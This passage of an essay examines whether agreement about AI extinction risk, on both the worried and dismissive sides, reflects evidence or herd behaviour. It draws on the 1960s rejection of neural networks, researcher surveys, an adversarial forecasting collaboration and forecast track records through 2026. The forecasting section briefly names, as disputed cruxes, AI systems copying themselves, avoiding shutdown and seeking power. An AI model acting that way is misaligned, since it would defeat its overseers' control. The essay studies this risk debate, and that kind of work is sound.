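### Whether study increases agreement

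If a view rests on good evidence, the people who have studied the subject most should be the most likely to accept it. If the view has spread mainly by imitation, people who study it carefully may find little evidence for it, and agreement would then be strongest among those who know only what others think.

This test detects weak evidence better than it detects cascades. In the seed example, 71% of cascades settle on the better seed. When they do, a grower who collected everyone's test results would almost always become more confident in the choice, even though the growers had reached it by imitation.

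Selection can also produce the expected pattern. People who have spent years studying a religion's scriptures are more likely to believe in the religion, partly because believers have more reason to study them. A fairer test would randomly assign people to study the question and record their opinions before and after. It would need to give them the best material from both sides, because if they spent a month reading only Bostrom or only LeCun, the test would measure the effect of one-sided persuasion.

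It also matters whether people study alone, since Miller reports mixed evidence about group discussion. The philosopher Jürgen Habermas cites psychological studies in which open criticism led people toward the truth, while Sunstein and Solomon cite others in which discussion made groups more extreme. If a reading group comes to agree, its members may have followed the evidence or one another.

### How opinion moves when news arrives

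In the seed example, one contrary public test was enough to unsettle a cascade, however many growers had joined it. But if ten growers had published their own test results and all favored the new seed, the odds in its favor would be 1,024 to 1. A contrary test would halve them to 512 to 1, and the growers would still be more than 99% sure.

An informed group should change its view a little on weak evidence and a lot on strong evidence. A sudden reversal after minor news suggests that the agreement was based on little evidence, but we would expect people who are paying attention to reverse after major news. Telling the two apart requires judging how significant the news is, which takes some knowledge of the subject.

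A cascade can also look sturdier than it is. If its members double count one another's opinions, they will see little reason to change their minds over one contrary result. Careers and grants can also keep people committed to a belief, and Greenberg suspects that contradicted claims persist in medicine longer than cascade theory would suggest.

Even when opinion changes, one herd may have replaced another, so it helps to know who changed their minds first and why. People who did so after examining the new evidence, but before hearing what colleagues thought, learned something. If most people changed their minds only after a famous colleague did, they may just have been following that colleague.

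### Earlier forecasts

People who understand a subject should be able to predict some of what happens in it, so an informed group should have a better record than outsiders, particularly on questions where their predictions differed. A group in a cascade will predict about as well as the few people whose judgments started it.

The forecasts have to be specific and written down beforehand. Otherwise it is easy to remember the hits and reinterpret the misses. A group can also be right by luck. If 32 groups each answer five yes-or-no questions by tossing a coin, on average one of them will get all five right, and people will hear about that one.

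A good forecasting record shows that somebody in the group knows the subject, but not that the others checked for themselves. A group that just followed one excellent forecaster would also have a good record. The record may also concern the wrong question, since someone can correctly predict what AI will be able to do and still be wrong about whether it will be dangerous.

### The rejection of neural networks

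AI research has its own example of a widely shared opinion that turned out to be wrong. In the late 1960s most of the field gave up on neural networks, the method behind today's leading AI systems. People often attribute this to *Perceptrons*, a 1969 book by Marvin Minsky and Seymour Papert, although in *One AI or Many?* Papert mocks this "standard version" as a fairy tale. In *Historical Sociology of Neural Network Research*, Olazaran (1991) reconstructed the episode from papers and interviews with participants.

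A neural network consists of simple connected units, and training adjusts the strength of each connection. Frank Rosenblatt's perceptron, the best-known early example, had only one layer of adjustable connections. That kind of network can't learn some simple rules, such as outputting "yes" when exactly one of two inputs is on. A network with more layers can represent that rule, but nobody at the time had a reliable way to train one.

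Minsky and Papert analyzed the limits of single-layer networks mathematically. They offered only an "intuitive judgement that the extension is sterile" for networks with more layers, and added that somebody might prove them wrong. Many readers nevertheless took their book as proof that all neural networks were a dead end. In 1970 Rosenblatt's colleague David Block protested that Minsky and Papert had treated a "temporary handhold" as "the final structure".

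Tracing the reasons back shows that the loss of confidence in neural networks had more than one source. Bernard Widrow's group at Stanford had tried to train networks with several adjustable layers and, as Widrow told Olazaran, "tried, and tried, and tried, but never succeeded". Around 1965 the group turned to adaptive antennas, where the same mathematics worked well. At the nearby Stanford Research Institute, Charles Rosen's group ran into the same obstacle while its funding was running out, and moved to symbolic AI, which builds programs that manipulate symbols according to explicit rules. Both groups had abandoned neural networks before *Perceptrons* came out, and had first-order evidence for doing so. But they were not wholly independent of Minsky and Papert, because many of the book's arguments were circulating by the mid-1960s.

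The wider field had less evidence to judge by. It accepted a guess about multilayer networks along with the proofs about single-layer ones, much as the medical authors had treated a suggestion about amyloid as fact. In 1976 Allen Newell and Herbert Simon, two leaders of symbolic AI, cited "the absence of specific competing hypotheses" as evidence for their approach. But competing hypotheses were scarce partly because researchers and funders had abandoned them, so Newell and Simon were treating a result of the field's choice as a further reason for it.

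Public silence also hid some disagreement. Widrow told Olazaran that the book's negative results were "pretty much irrelevant" to the more complicated networks the group had studied. But Widrow had moved on to other work and did not try to answer Minsky and Papert. A student who knew only that Widrow had left the field could easily have counted him as another expert who agreed with them.

The way opinion later changed doesn't fit a pure cascade. A few researchers, including Hinton, kept working on neural networks through the 1970s without persuading the rest of the field. Interest revived in the 1980s, when back-propagation made it practical to train networks with several layers. By then symbolic AI had the large grants, the best access to computers and the leading laboratories, which made it hard to dissent. Rosenblatt had failed to win major funding from the defense agency that paid for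 most large AI projects, and died in 1971.

Olazaran's *A Sociological Study of the Official History of the Perceptrons Controversy* (1996) attributes the belief that neural networks had failed to the growing authority of symbolic AI. Olazaran probably gives too little weight to technical reasons. The thesis comes from Edinburgh, where Bloor worked, and assumes from the outset that one side's technical superiority results from winning a controversy and can't be the reason it won. That leaves little room for the simpler explanation that people gave up on neural networks because they couldn't get multilayer ones to work. Many of the interviews also date from 1989, when neural networks were back in fashion and their early supporters had reason to remember keeping faith in them.

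The rejection of neural networks was, then, at most partly a cascade. A few groups gave up for sound reasons, and the wider field drew a stronger conclusion than they had. Nils Nilsson, a member of Rosen's group, recalled that when the group stopped, he still thought neural networks "would have some use at some future time". In the mid-1970s, an outsider who counted researchers would have found very few working on neural networks. An outsider who looked into why would have found three groups, including Rosenblatt's, that had struggled to train a multilayer network, and nobody who had shown that it couldn't be done.

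## How both groups have responded to arguments and events

Nobody seems to have mapped either camp's citations the way Greenberg mapped those in papers on amyloid. There are other ways to test for herding, because researchers have guessed what their colleagues believe, forecasters have spent weeks arguing about AI risk, and AI has changed enough since 2022 that we can see who predicted what and who changed their mind. The evidence covers the two camps unevenly, since most of it concerns machine learning researchers or forecasters in general, only some of whom dismiss AI risk.

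### What researchers think their colleagues believe

If many researchers feared a catastrophe but kept quiet about it, a survey should find that more of them are worried than their colleagues expect. *What Do NLP Researchers Believe?* (Michael, Holtzman and colleagues, 2023) reports a survey that could reveal such a gap. In May and June 2022, the team asked researchers in natural language processing (NLP), the part of AI that deals with human language, whether they agreed with a list of statements, and then what share of the field they thought would agree. The results cover 327 people, about 5% of those who had co-written at least two recent papers at the field's main venues.

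| Statement | Agreed | Predicted |
|---|---|---|
| AI decisions could plausibly cause a catastrophe this century at least as bad as all-out nuclear war | 36% | 37% |
| Understanding artificial general intelligence and its risks and benefits should be a significant priority for NLP researchers | 58% | 56% |
| Automation could plausibly change society this century as much as the Industrial Revolution did | 73% | 57% |
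| Scaling up existing techniques will be enough to solve practically any important problem in NLP | 17% | 47% |

The percentages leave out people who did not take a side.

On average, researchers guessed almost exactly how many of their colleagues thought an AI catastrophe plausible, so there is no sign of hidden worry. The guesses were coarse, since respondents picked from five ranges, each 20 points wide, and an average can be right when most individual guesses are wrong. But the survey would have shown a large gap, such as 60% being worried while everyone guessed 37%. In 2022, Bensinger argued that silence was hiding researchers' fears. The survey is fairly strong evidence against pluralistic ignorance about catastrophe in this field that year, though it doesn't rule out a cascade.

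Researchers were much worse at guessing their colleagues' opinion of scaling, which means building the same kinds of system with more data and computing power. They overestimated how much their colleagues expected from current methods. A student who deferred to what looked like nearly half the field would have adopted a view that five in six researchers with an opinion rejected. Michael and colleagues suggest that public excitement about larger models did not reflect what the field thought. The overestimate also does not fit the story that the field's culture mocks talk of powerful AI.

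In the survey, 73% thought AI could bring revolutionary social change, which was more than respondents had predicted. That makes it the "surprisingly popular" answer, the one Prelec's method selects, though it may just be an opinion that people rarely mention at work. Respondents' guesses about how many people thought AI could cause a catastrophe matched actual opinions, so the method doesn't support either answer to that question over the other.

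The sample was not typical of the field. Americans made up 58% of respondents but 35% of the main professional society's members, and 37% of respondents had heard of the survey through Twitter, where some of them probably also formed their impressions of their colleagues. The survey also predates ChatGPT by half a year.

In 2023 Grace and colleagues asked 671 researchers how much they disagreed with the typical AI researcher about when machines would outperform people at everything. Of these, 44% said "not much", 46% said "a moderate amount" and 10% said "a lot". People who knowingly followed the crowd would have said "not much". But the other answers are weak evidence of independence, because most people like to believe they think for themselves. There seems to be no comparable survey of what believers in AI risk think other believers' views are.

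### Forecasters who argued for eight weeks

People who have merely copied a view should hold it less strongly after hearing good reasons against it. The Forecasting Research Institute ran an Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament in the summer of 2022. The institute's research director says in 80,000 Hours' *Ezra Karger on what superforecasters and experts think about existential risks* that policy debates depend on estimates of these risks that hardly anyone states, and that he and his colleagues wanted to make those estimates explicit.

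One forecasting tournament included 88 superforecasters, who have outstanding records of predicting world events, and experts on AI, nuclear weapons and biological threats. They made forecasts alone and then argued about them in teams. According to Grace and colleagues, the median estimate of the chance that AI would cause human extinction by 2100 was 0.38% among superforecasters and 3% among AI experts. The experts' figure is imprecise, with a 95% confidence interval from about 0.5% to 10%. Neither group persuaded the other to revise its long-term estimates by much, according to You On AI Field Guide's *Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament*.

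The Forecasting Research Institute followed up in April and May 2023 with a smaller, more intensive adversarial collaboration, in which opponents work together to find out why they disagree. *Results from an adversarial collaboration on AI risk*, published in 2024, describes 22 participants, half of them skeptical of an AI catastrophe and half concerned about one. Staff at Open Philanthropy, which paid for the project, and other effective altruists had suggested the concerned participants. Over eight weeks, both groups read background material, debated online and talked on video calls.

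| Median answer | Skeptics | Concerned |
|---|---|---|
| Hours spent on the project | 80 | 31 |
| Existential catastrophe from AI by 2100, before | 0.10% | 25% |
| The same, after | 0.12% | 20% |
| AI that outdoes people in over 95% of economically relevant fields by 2100 | 90% | 88% |
| Date when AI replaces humans as the main force shaping the future | 2450 | 2045 |
| Severe harm to humanity from AI within 1,000 years | 30% | 40% |

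Each group's estimate moved toward the other's by about a fifth of its original value. The concerned group's estimate started at 250 times the skeptics' and ended at 167 times. Many participants did not attribute even these changes to the arguments they had heard.

Both groups could summarize each other's arguments well, which the institute counts as moderate evidence that misunderstanding was not the cause of their disagreement. However, one reader of the results noticed that the skeptics' summary of the concerned group's case left out the point that opened the group's own summary, which was that avoiding extinction requires many things to go right, some of which seem unlikely.

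The institute also had both groups look for *cruxes*, questions whose answers would be known by 2030 and would change their minds. One of the best was whether METR, an organization that evaluates AI systems, or a similar group would find that AI had dangerous abilities such as copying itself and avoiding shutdown. Skeptics said a real demonstration would shift their views, which theoretical arguments had not done. The concerned group would worry less if years went by without one. Yet the institute expects the answer to one of the top cruxes to narrow the gap between the groups by only about 5%, or roughly one percentage point out of twenty.

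Part of the trouble was that the two groups needed different evidence to change their minds. The concerned participants' best cruxes were mostly about whether researchers learn to make AI do what people intend, while the skeptics' were about lethal technologies and AI visibly seeking power. The groups also started from different views of history. Skeptics assumed that the world usually changes slowly, while the concerned group thought of the large mammals that died out on most continents after humans arrived.

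In a strict cascade, one more piece of evidence about as strong as a single person's private information is enough to make some people switch views. Both groups spent weeks with the other side's best arguments and hardly changed their views, which suggests that neither was relying only on a few leaders' conclusions. This evidence is about equally strong for both groups, but only moderate. The institute picked people who disagreed strongly, so it probably missed anyone who had copied an opinion and held it weakly. People also find it hard to abandon a view they have defended, even if they first copied it.

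Scholars rarely change sides in adversarial collaborations on any subject. *Reflections on adversarial collaboration from the adversaries* asked scientists who had taken part in them whether they or their opponents had shifted their beliefs. About 34% reported a shift, 24% reported none, and 41% answered, in effect, "it's complicated". The skeptics and the concerned were therefore not unusually stubborn.

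One finding from a study by Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues points toward herding on both sides. For each group, one of the most informative questions was whether its own *peers* would change their minds about AI risk. Peers might change their minds because something alarming or reassuring had happened, and their change would then be a sign of it. But if everyone is watching everyone else, a group can hold a position long after most of its members have begun to doubt it. The researchers wonder how much explicit argument drives these beliefs, compared with worldviews that people struggle to put into words. They published the study in a journal as *Belief updating in AI-risk debates: Exploring the limits of adversarial collaboration* (2025).

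Superforecasters' views are also useful evidence because most of them belong neither to the safety community nor to machine learning. They studied the case for AI risk at length and gave low estimates, which lends the dismissers' conclusion some support from outside their field. One commenter on the results defended the believers' long chain of reasoning, saying that predicting a break with history takes more explanation than pointing out that nothing like it has happened before. Another agreed but said that failing to persuade people with such good forecasting records is an "extremely strong signal" that the reasoning isn't good enough.

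The skeptics weren't quite dismissers, though. Many of them found their own forecasts worryingly high, and 0.12% is about 1 in 830.

### A year of warnings

Between the AI Impacts surveys of summer 2022 and October 2023, OpenAI released ChatGPT, Hinton and Bengio began warning the public, and hundreds of scientists signed a one-sentence statement on the risk of extinction from AI. The two surveys asked nearly the same questions, so Grace and colleagues could compare the answers.

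| | 2022 | 2023 |
|---|---|---|
| Year by which machines have an even chance of beating people at every task | 2060 | 2047 |
| Median chance of an extremely bad outcome | 5% | 5% |
| Mean chance of an extremely bad outcome | 14% | 9% |
| Gave that outcome at least 10% | 48% | 38% |
| Want society to give AI safety research more priority | 68% | 70% |

The share of machine learning researchers who gave an extremely bad outcome at least a 10% chance fell by ten points that year. If researchers took their opinion of the risk from eminent believers, the share should have risen, especially then. The drop is more than four times the standard error, so chance is unlikely to explain it. A change in the sample doesn't explain it well either. The 2023 survey covered six publication venues instead of two, but people from the original two answered much like the rest.

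Different dropout rates might explain some of the fall. In 2022, only 559 of the 738 participants answered this question, compared with 2,704 of 2,778 in 2023. Those who dropped out in 2022 may have been less interested and less worried. But dropout could explain the whole fall only if no more than about 7% of them held this view, compared with 48% of those who answered.

The result is fairly good evidence that most researchers weren't following Hinton and Bengio, though some may have followed LeCun, or colleagues who found the publicity embarrassing. The average probability they gave to an extremely *good* outcome also fell slightly, so they seem to have backed away a little from both extremes.

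Researchers' forecasts of when AI would match people shifted by only one year between 2016 and 2022, then moved 13 years closer in about fourteen months. Researchers had just watched language models do things that many had not expected, so the change looks like a response to evidence about AI itself rather than to other people's opinions.

For 32 specific tasks that appeared in both surveys, such as folding laundry or writing a bestseller, the expected date moved only one year earlier on average, and for 11 of them it moved later. Most of those tasks were already expected soon, which left less room for their dates to move earlier. Still, if researchers had carefully reconsidered what AI could do, they might have changed their forecasts for specific tasks as well as their overall forecast. Some of the 13-year shift in the overall forecast may reflect a change of mood that researchers picked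 up from one another or from the news.

Support among researchers for slowing AI development may have grown since 2023. In AI Impacts' *2023 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* (2023), 35% of researchers said that slower progress would make them most optimistic about humanity's future, and 38% said faster progress would. In the November 2026 survey, more than half of the AI researchers questioned wanted to slow or stop frontier development. The questions and samples differ too much to measure the change. Researchers also saw both better AI and many more worried colleagues in those three years, so either could explain a shift.

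### Why Hinton and Bengio changed their minds

Hinton left Google in May 2023 and told The New York Times that he used to think machines smarter than people were 30 to 50 years away or more, but no longer thought so. In interviews that spring, he gave technical reasons for changing his mind. Language models seemed to know far more than any one person, with far fewer connections than a human brain, so their way of learning might be better than the brain's. Many copies of a model can also learn different things and then share everything they learned, which people can't do.

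In March 2023, before Hinton's announcement, Bengio signed an open letter that called for a six-month pause in training the most powerful AI systems. The announcement therefore can't have persuaded him, though the two are old colleagues and may well have talked. ChatGPT had convinced him that human-level AI, which he had expected to take decades or longer, might be only years away. He has also said that he knew the arguments for AI risk long before and didn't take them seriously enough, partly because it is painful to think that your life's work could do great harm.

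Both men were responding to AI systems in their own area of expertise, and neither needed Yudkowsky to interpret them. This is good evidence that two of the most prominent believers did not simply follow the herd. But their opinions are not fully independent, because they reacted to the same systems in the same few months. LeCun saw those systems too and drew the opposite conclusion.

Bengio admitted that before 2023 he, like Krueger, had known about the danger and put it aside without answering the arguments that it was real. If one of the field's best-read scientists did that, other researchers who weren't worried then surely did too, though we can't tell how many from two admissions.

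Some people followed Hinton, like the friend in the essay on deep learning pioneers. But the 2023 survey shows no sign that machine learning researchers as a whole rushed to join him, as we would expect them to if the prestige of laureates were driving a cascade.

### Arguments that lost a premise

Believers worked out much of their case before language models existed, and parts of it have aged badly. The hypothetical paperclip maximizer follows its instruction without regard for what its makers meant, while a modern chatbot usually understands what people mean. Believers answer that understanding what people want is different from caring about it. Bensinger drew that distinction in a 2013 essay, so believers did not invent it to explain away ChatGPT.

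Many believers have dropped the idea that a small team's program will rewrite itself and soon take over the world. They now worry about huge systems that companies train at great expense and can't fully inspect.

A belief that depends on certain arguments should weaken when some of them fail. Garfinkel's fairly low estimate of the risk is consistent with this. Yudkowsky's estimate rose while the argument for a sudden jump in AI capabilities was losing support within the field. Faster progress and slow work on safety could justify some of that rise. But a reader who deferred to him in 2012 because of that argument, and still does, probably never relied on it much.

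Dismissers have the same problem with timing. Ng's 2015 line about Mars assumed that the danger was far off, and that reason has become much weaker since. Anyone who relied on it should be more worried now, yet Ng still calls warnings of extinction science fiction. He and Yudkowsky may both have better reasons now. But when people on either side keep the same conclusion while their reasons change, it is a mild sign that their belief never depended entirely on the reasons they gave.

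### Forecasts and results

Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, has reviewed the forecasts that 421 people made for the end of 2025. Three quarters of them gave more than a 10% chance that machines better than people at every task would lead to an outcome as bad as extinction, so most were believers. Their median forecasts came out like this:

| Forecast for the end of 2025 | Median forecast | Result |
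|---|---|---|
| Machine learning research problems (human experts = 1) | 1.1 | 1.13 |
| Fixing real software problems | 88% | 80.9% |
| Professional hacking puzzles | 62% | 82% |
| Simple tasks on a computer | 60% | 72.6% |
| Extremely hard mathematics problems | 40% | 40.7% |
| Yearly revenue rate of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI together | $16 billion | $30.4 billion |
| Americans who name technology as the country's most important problem | 2% | 0.6% |

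These people forecast test scores well and financial figures badly. They also gave only a 30% chance that OpenAI would raise from "medium" to "high" its rating of the danger that its models could help someone make biological, chemical or nuclear weapons. OpenAI did raise it. They underestimated AI about as often as they overestimated it, whereas we would expect overestimates nearly everywhere if they had only been repeating alarming predictions. They most overestimated how much the public would care.

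This is moderate evidence that the group as a whole knew something about AI's progress, but not that each member did. Epoch AI does not score the less worried quarter separately, so dismissers might have done just as well. In the only similar comparison, people who expected machines to surpass humans by 2030 did about as well as people who expected it later.

The persuasion tournament allows a better comparison, since both sides answered the same questions. You On AI Field Guide recounts that a September 2025 follow-up found both groups had badly underestimated AI's near-term progress. Superforecasters had given only a 9.7% probability to AI benchmark results that then occurred. An outsider who trusts superforecasters about extinction because they are very good at predicting elections and wars should also consider how poorly they predicted AI progress.

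Machine learning researchers made a larger mistake about mathematics. In the 2023 AI Impacts survey, they expected AI to produce publishable theorems or solve a famous open problem about 20 years after it could write a bestselling novel, and so no earlier than about 2043. *Notes on Generative AI for Mathematical Research* (Liu, 2026) gives the dates of what happened instead. In May 2026, an OpenAI model disproved a conjecture by Paul Erdős about how many pairs among a set of points in a plane can be exactly one unit apart. One mathematician writes in *Remarks on the disproof of the unit distance conjecture* (2026) that if a human had sent the paper to the *Annals of Mathematics*, he would have recommended accepting it "without any hesitation". On November 20, the mathematician Levent Alpöge announced that he and Anthropic's Claude had proved the Riemann hypothesis, a problem open since 1859.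 He released the proof in a form that a computer can check.

One milestone in the survey required AI to solve a long-standing problem "without more input from humans". Alpöge's collaboration with Claude may not meet that condition, though the OpenAI disproof comes much closer. The other milestone required AI to prove publishable theorems routinely and to think of them too. AI now does the proving. In October 2026 OpenAI released 722 manuscripts from about 4,000 problems that a single model had attempted, but those problems already existed. Even on a strict reading of the milestones, the researchers' forecast looks well over a decade too slow.

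In 2020 the computer scientist Christian Szegedy made a much cruder forecast that did better. He noted that computers had overtaken people at chess in the 1990s and at Go in the 2010s, and concluded that they would do so at proving theorems by 2030. *Calabi-Yau at 50* (2026) says that mathematicians took this for a joke because it relied on two data points, and that the estimate now looks conservative. One good forecast is not enough reason to trust everything Szegedy says about AI.

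The believers' longer record is also mixed, since Yudkowsky once expected nanotechnology by 2010. But worried forecasters have predicted the pace of AI progress over the past few years more accurately than most machine learning researchers did in 2023. The comparison is somewhat unfair to the researchers, who were forecasting decades ahead, while Epoch's group was forecasting one year ahead.

### Capability and danger

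Forecasts of AI's abilities only partly test views about its danger. In the adversarial collaboration, the skeptics gave a 90% chance of very powerful AI by 2100 and the concerned group gave 88%. No result on a mathematics test could have distinguished between their views, and the institute found that progress in many abilities was a poor crux. The groups disagreed about whether such systems would develop goals that lead to extinction, how hard it would be to kill everyone, and how well society would respond.

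The record matters a good deal to dismissers whose objection is about timing, but much less to those who think, as Etzioni does, that intelligence doesn't bring autonomy. The mathematician Sergiu Klainerman takes AI's achievements seriously enough to worry about the future of the profession. Yet Klainerman (2026), in *Will AI kill us all—or just make mathematicians obsolete?*, writes that people in AI use superintelligence as "a cool doomsday scenario to scare all of us with".

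Until a few months ago, the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel would have said superintelligence was most of a decade away or more. In *The avalanche that hit math is coming for AI development* (2026), he now expects AI to match the best human AI researchers within a couple of years, and the best experts in every field by 2030.

Patel's main reason is the speed of progress in mathematics. Patel thinks AI research suits AI even better than mathematics does, because AI companies need methods that work and don't much care about elegant theories. The essay also cites METR, whose staff spent three months inside Anthropic and concluded that progress there on well-defined tasks was twice as fast as a year earlier, mostly because of AI. According to Anthropic's own figures, Claude led more than 26% of the company's AI research and development in August, up from less than 1% in February.

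Patel's change of mind looks more like learning than following the herd. In *Responding to objections to recursive self-improvement* (2026), he says he had spent a year and a half arguing that AI's weakness at learning made it less useful at work. He gave reasons that readers could check, and one of them was wrong. He wrote that AI had solved a Millennium Prize problem, one of seven questions that each carry a million-dollar reward. But OpenAI's September proof about the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe how fluids move, dealt with a fluid under an outside force, and Liu points out that this isn't the prize problem. Alpöge's announcement about the Riemann hypothesis, which is a prize problem, came a week after the essay.

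Patel had also been debating the question with AI researchers for months, so he didn't make the change in isolation. If many of his listeners now move their dates forward, an outsider should still count the essay's evidence only once.

The essay is about when superintelligence will arrive, and someone could accept all of it and still expect things to go well. Two weeks later, Patel hosted a discussion between Kokotajlo and Ege Erdil, a researcher known for long timelines. Patel (2026) says in *AI researchers debate what we should do next* that they agreed on much more than he had expected. Erdil gave about a 20% chance that an intelligence explosion would produce AI better than any human expert before 2029, and Kokotajlo gave more than 50%. Neither thought the difference was very important.

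Kokotajlo and Erdil disagreed more about how AI systems will treat people once the systems far outnumber and outthink them, and about whether the fairly good behavior of today's systems is any evidence of this. For 2027, Kokotajlo expects superintelligence, while Erdil expects AI that can fold laundry at about human speed. By the end of next year it should be clear which of them was closer, but they could still disagree about how future systems will behave.
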